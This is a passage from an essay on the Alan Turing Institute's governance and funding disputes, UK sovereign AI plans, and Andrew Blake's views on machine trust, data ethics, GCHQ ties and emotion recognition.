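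A more careful assessment followed in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), which set out the conclusions of Jennings's panel after its work through 2023. The panel found high-quality research and "clear value" in the institute's work, and praised its research engineers. It also found that the founding universities' hold on governance was one of the barriers to the institute acting for the whole country. Some researchers felt shut out, and some saw the institute as a competitor. Others thought a single university could have done the work, though the panel also heard the opposite view. Financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all of its public money.

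The panel still recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding, provided the institute reformed its governance and produced proper strategic, business and financial plans. Its most useful advice was for the institute to take on problems too complex for any one university. Otherwise the institute would be an expensive layer on top of the universities, whether its funding was broad or strategic.

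The government awarded the institute £100 million in 2024, but at the end of that year 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership as the institute began cutting jobs and projects. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute urging it to concentrate on defence and asking for new leadership. He suggested that he might otherwise withdraw its funding. Staff then complained anonymously to the Charity Commission about misuse of public funds and a "toxic internal culture", and warned that the institute could collapse, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*.

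Like Kyle, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted drastic change. That same month it said the institute should be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up" (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*, 2025). Defence was already one of the institute's three main themes, along with health and the environment, and the intelligence agency GCHQ had been a partner from the beginning. The government mostly complained that the institute spread its effort too thinly. In *Alan Turing Institute*, a written answer in the House of Lords, the minister Vallance (2025) called for a shift from "a broad portfolio of projects" to a more focused model.

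The institute agreed to do more defence work while keeping some projects in health and the environment, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September 2025. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that such a narrow focus would exclude many academics, and that people might stop seeing the institute as the national one.

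This episode suggests a reason for broad funding that Blake did not mention. A minister who funds one subject can later switch to another, and researchers who joined to work on health or public services then have to adapt or leave. The government's spokesperson called the institute "an independent organisation" while defending a letter that threatened its main source of income. The independence that attracted Blake in 2015 evidently depended on ministers being content with the institute's work.

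UKRI's midterm review in April 2026 supported Kyle's position. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers found scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. By 30 November, a review had found "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

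### Sovereign AI

The institute's new head, George Williamson, previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. In October 2026 he argued for *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a country controls itself and that no foreign company or government can cut off. He said that defence, healthcare and critical infrastructure already use AI, and that Britain should not depend entirely on systems that it cannot inspect or that others could switch off.

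He had a recent example from June 2026, when the American government temporarily blocked foreign access to the best models of Anthropic, a leading AI company. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that Williamson accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big laboratories, and suggested that it could instead build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

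The council that had proposed the institute in 2013 now had the same worry. It warned that Britain risked becoming merely a valuable customer for other countries' AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The government's own sovereignty plan is worth £1.1 billion (SC Media UK, *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*), about what DeepMind was spending in a single year before 2023.

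Whether this is enough depends on what the money is for. It will not buy a rival to the leading American models, and by Blair and Hague's standard a model that cannot compete globally is not worth funding. But a backup only has to be adequate, for example to keep a hospital running until it regains access to a foreign system. The harder problem is that a foreign government can also restrict the chips that a domestic model runs on.

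Blake did not discuss sovereignty in 2024, and the BBC, Times Higher Education and Stan do not quote him on it or on the institute's later troubles. His argument is weakest on sovereignty because it is about discovery. A government that wants a dependable system for its hospitals does not need to guess which scientific idea will win in thirty years, and leaving researchers to choose their own topics is unlikely to produce such a system. His warning applies more to the choice of technology. If British experts had designed a sovereign AI programme in the 1990s, and most of them had shared Blake's opinion of Hinton, they would probably have left out neural networks.

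## Data ethics and public trust

In arguing for broad funding, Blake asked the public to trust scientists to choose their own topics, but he said much less about why anyone should trust what those scientists build. *Data ethics* is the study of how people may rightly use data and algorithms, including questions of privacy, fairness and accountability. The Alan Turing Institute did a fair amount of it while Blake was there, but most of that work is under other people's names. His known remarks on the subject are few and mostly technical.

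### Blake's words on trust

When the institute announced his appointment in 2015, Blake said it had a "societally important mission", according to the University of Cambridge, but he did not specify its obligations to society. Two years later he gave a prize lecture to BCS, the British computing society. BCS's abstract, *Machines that learn to see*, contrasts models that explain an image as a series of steps with "black-box machines" trained on more and more data. Blake thought each approach had strengths and was mainly interested in combining them.

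Blake (2019) asked "Can we trust the judgement of machines that see?" in *Computer Vision*, a public lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge. He said these machines were already recognising faces at entrances and diagnosing disease from scans, and were starting to drive cars. But a neural network processes signals in many intermediate stages that people cannot easily interpret, so it is hard to know why it reached a decision. Researchers had also found that they could often reverse a network's decision "surprisingly easily" with specially designed inputs, known as adversarial examples.

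*Artificial Intelligence at Cambridge University* (2019), a student's write-up for the sixth-form college MPW, gives more of the lecture. Blake said that the error rate in classifying images had fallen from almost 30 per cent in 2010 to about 3 per cent in 2016, compared with about 6 per cent for humans. But an attacker who knew how a network worked could fool it by adding a pattern of noise to a picture, or even by sticking paper onto a real object. A machine can therefore beat people on average and still make mistakes that no person would make. Blake's last topic was safety-critical systems such as driverless cars, where a mistake could kill the passengers. He deserves credit for raising these doubts in public while he was advising FiveAI, a driverless-car company.

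These doubts all concern whether the machine gets the right answer. Blake's abstract does not discuss who may point a camera at whom, or who should be responsible for the harm when the machine is wrong. The student's article ends with privacy and data ownership, but those reflections are the student's own. The published version of the lecture, *Computer Vision* (2021), opens with the same question about the machine's judgement. Blake may have said more about the other questions elsewhere, but this lecture seems to be his fullest public statement on trust.

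### The proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence

In February 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *The big data dilemma* recommended creating a Council of Data Ethics within the institute, to help balance privacy and security against public benefit. The committee thought that public distrust over privacy was "often well founded". It cited care.data, a failed NHS scheme for sharing patients' records, and warned the government against a second such failure.

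In April ministers accepted the need for independent oversight and said they would consider how to establish a council. They called the institute "well placed to play a leading role". Their reasons were partly economic, as they expected clear guidance to help data science develop faster and give Britain a global advantage.

The institute was already working on the subject. In May it held a summit with the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of Oxford University, where the favoured option was a national council that would be convened by the Turing and modelled on Britain's existing council for bioethics. It also hosted a workshop to plan its own research. The Oxford Internet Institute's *What is data ethics?* (2016) announced a paper by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo that set out the context for this new field. Floridi also chaired the Turing's Data Ethics Group.

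In October the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) went further and proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the institute. The MPs had heard about opaque decisions, biased training data and press reports that Google DeepMind had access to NHS patients' records. Companies, engineers' associations and the European Parliament were working on ethical rules, but the head of Nesta, an innovation charity, had complained that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

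The Commission would have drawn up principles for developing and using AI, and advised the government on any regulation needed to limit it. Its members would have included lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists, along with people from industry, charities and the public. The MPs thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but they wanted the scrutiny to begin at once.

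The MPs also wrote that the government was already setting up the Council of Data Ethics inside the institute, but ministers had promised only to consider how to establish one. The MPs asked the new Commission to coordinate its work with this council, which did not yet exist.

Sir Alan Wilson, the chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, replied in a letter on 21 October (Alan Turing Institute, 2016). He said the institute would welcome the chance to "lead the creation of the Commission" if the recommendation went ahead, as Tech Monitor reported. Wilson's offer is not evidence of what Blake thought. The website of DataSig, an academic research project, gives Blake's title at the institute as research director, which suggests that he looked after the science while Wilson dealt with Parliament.

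### What the government did instead

Ministers never created the Commission, probably in part because they had another source of advice. On the day the MPs reported, the Royal Society (2016) pointed out that it was already reviewing the governance of data with the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences. Ottoline Leyser, who later ran UKRI, co-chaired the review. When the government replied to the MPs in January 2017, she and her co-chair welcomed its "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation, according to the British Academy (2017).

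The two academies then held a seminar on what a new body to oversee data governance should do. The government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the Budget of 22 November 2017, as the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management* notes. The British Academy welcomed the plan, which it said followed the academies' joint recommendations. The government had taken up the idea of a national body but had not given it to the institute.

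Six days after the Budget, the institute gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists the institute's witness as Mark Briers, its programme director for defence and security, and does not include Blake among the oral witnesses. Briers was a reasonable choice because the session was about cybersecurity and the misuse of AI.

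A peer asked whether AI researchers should have a code of ethics. Briers said yes, if it consisted of principles and guidelines rather than definitive rules. Chris Hankin, a computer scientist at Imperial College, suggested that the institute might promote one. Briers replied that this "could be part of our agenda" and that he was sure Wilson and others would consider it. The answer was modest for an institute that had offered to lead a national commission 13 months earlier, although nobody had given it the mandate.

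In June 2018 the UK government told the Lords that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would consult the public extensively, respond to their concerns about data and give businesses clearer guidance. That November, the government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) described the CDEI's purpose as supporting "ethical and innovative uses" of data and AI. SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* lists Floridi on the founding board. The chair was Roger Taylor, who had founded a healthcare data company. The Alan Turing Institute helped the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, to set up the Ada Lovelace Institute with £5 million to study how data and AI affect people and society.

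The public may not have lost out. A commission at the Turing would have been further from ministers, but it would have had to judge technologies that the institute's partners were using or developing. The OR Society's *Blackett 2016*, a report on one of Blake's lectures, names those partners as Lloyd's Register, GCHQ, Intel and HSBC. The CDEI avoided this conflict but had another, because it answered to a government that is one of the largest users of personal data.

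Both were also designed to give advice. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory had told the MPs that people trust airlines partly because of strict regulation and robust investigations when things go wrong. If he was right, an advisory body can earn only limited trust, because it cannot make a company hand over its records after an accident.

Taylor stepped down in 2021, still convinced that there was "no inherent contradiction" between ethics and innovation (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (Dunn, 2023) describes some of the centre's later work, including a programme to help innovators who were unsure whether they could use data legally and in a trustworthy way. The centre also ran prize challenges with the American government for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while revealing less of it. This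 work was useful, but much of it was meant to reassure people who use data, and the public needs reassurance for different reasons. In 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping the word "ethics".

### Working with GCHQ

The institute announced its partnership with GCHQ at the same time as Blake's appointment, so he inherited it. The University of Cambridge said the institute and GCHQ would work on "open access and commercial data-analysis methods". Two years earlier, Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, had leaked documents showing how much internet traffic GCHQ was collecting. Blake's 2015 statement mentioned links to commerce and industry but not to GCHQ, and he does not seem to have defended or criticised the partnership in public.

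There is a good case for it. GCHQ was going to analyse large amounts of data anyway, and will probably do so more competently if it talks to outside statisticians. The terms suggest methods that other people could read about or buy, so critics could at least examine the mathematics.

Research on security can also protect privacy. Briers told the Lords that AI was getting better at combining sources of data and could therefore identify people in supposedly anonymous records. Hospitals need defences against this as much as intelligence agencies do. One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to data to hide individuals.

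The main objection is that the public can read a paper describing a method without ever learning what data an intelligence agency applies it to. Hankin described software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. A company can use this to catch hackers, but an intelligence agency could use similar methods to watch people who have done nothing wrong.

A close relationship with the agency can also affect what researchers publish. Hankin said that the research institute he led was happy to let the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, check papers before publication. His reason was sensible, because publishing a newly discovered weakness too early helps attackers. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether an agency has held back a paper for safety or to avoid embarrassment. The Turing's arrangements may have been different from those at Hankin's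 institute.

An institute can probably work with GCHQ and still do trustworthy research on data ethics if it publishes the terms of the partnership and keeps control of its results. Serving as the national arbiter of data ethics is much harder. A commission concerned with privacy would eventually have had to consider state surveillance, and this one would have been based at an institute that had GCHQ as a partner. The MPs did not mention this when they recommended the location. The conflict would be worse now that ministers have pushed the institute towards defence.

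### Emotion recognition at Samsung

In a Samsung press release on the 2018 launch of the company's Cambridge lab, Blake is quoted as speaking of "exploring areas like emotion recognition" and saying that the aim was technology that would improve people's lives. Samsung may have helped to write the statement.

According to MPW, Blake's 2019 lecture described eye trackers that could help distinguish people with schizophrenia from people without it, and a system that tracked key points on a face to classify its expressions. A phone that detected its owner's frustration could also offer help. The experts Samsung named as cooperating with the lab included Maja Pantic, the Imperial professor who had warned about companies hiring away academics.

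But the company was also selling televisions and phones. It wanted its AI to be "always there" and to need little intervention from the user, and it expected household devices to produce "fascinating insights about the lives of users". It also promised to protect privacy, which is hard to reconcile with gathering those insights. A television that reads faces would reveal more about a family than their viewing history does, and it would also read the faces of guests who had not consented.

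Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons. The systems are unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring, who may not be free to refuse.

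The ban does not cover laboratory research or a phone used at home, so most of what Blake seems to have had in mind would still be lawful in the EU. The Act does not apply to uses within Britain. But it would stop an employer in France from using the same software to monitor the moods of call-centre staff.

Blake's way of thinking about trust suits the EU's first ground better than its second. If a machine misreads faces, engineers can try to fix it with better data and more testing. But if the objection is that managers should not monitor employees' feelings, a more accurate machine makes the problem worse. Taylor's view that ethics and innovation do not conflict is also harder to defend here, because sometimes the ethical decision is not to sell the product.

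Monitoring staff was a fairly obvious misuse of emotion recognition even in 2018, and Blake does not seem to have said publicly what limits he would have put on it. He could reply that a scientist who explores a technology is not responsible for everything others do with it. Briers made a similar point to the Lords about 3D printers, whose designers may not have foreseen that somebody would print a weapon. Banning the printers would have meant giving up their medical benefits. But Briers also thought that researchers had a duty to make sure their work did not lend itself to "obvious misuse".
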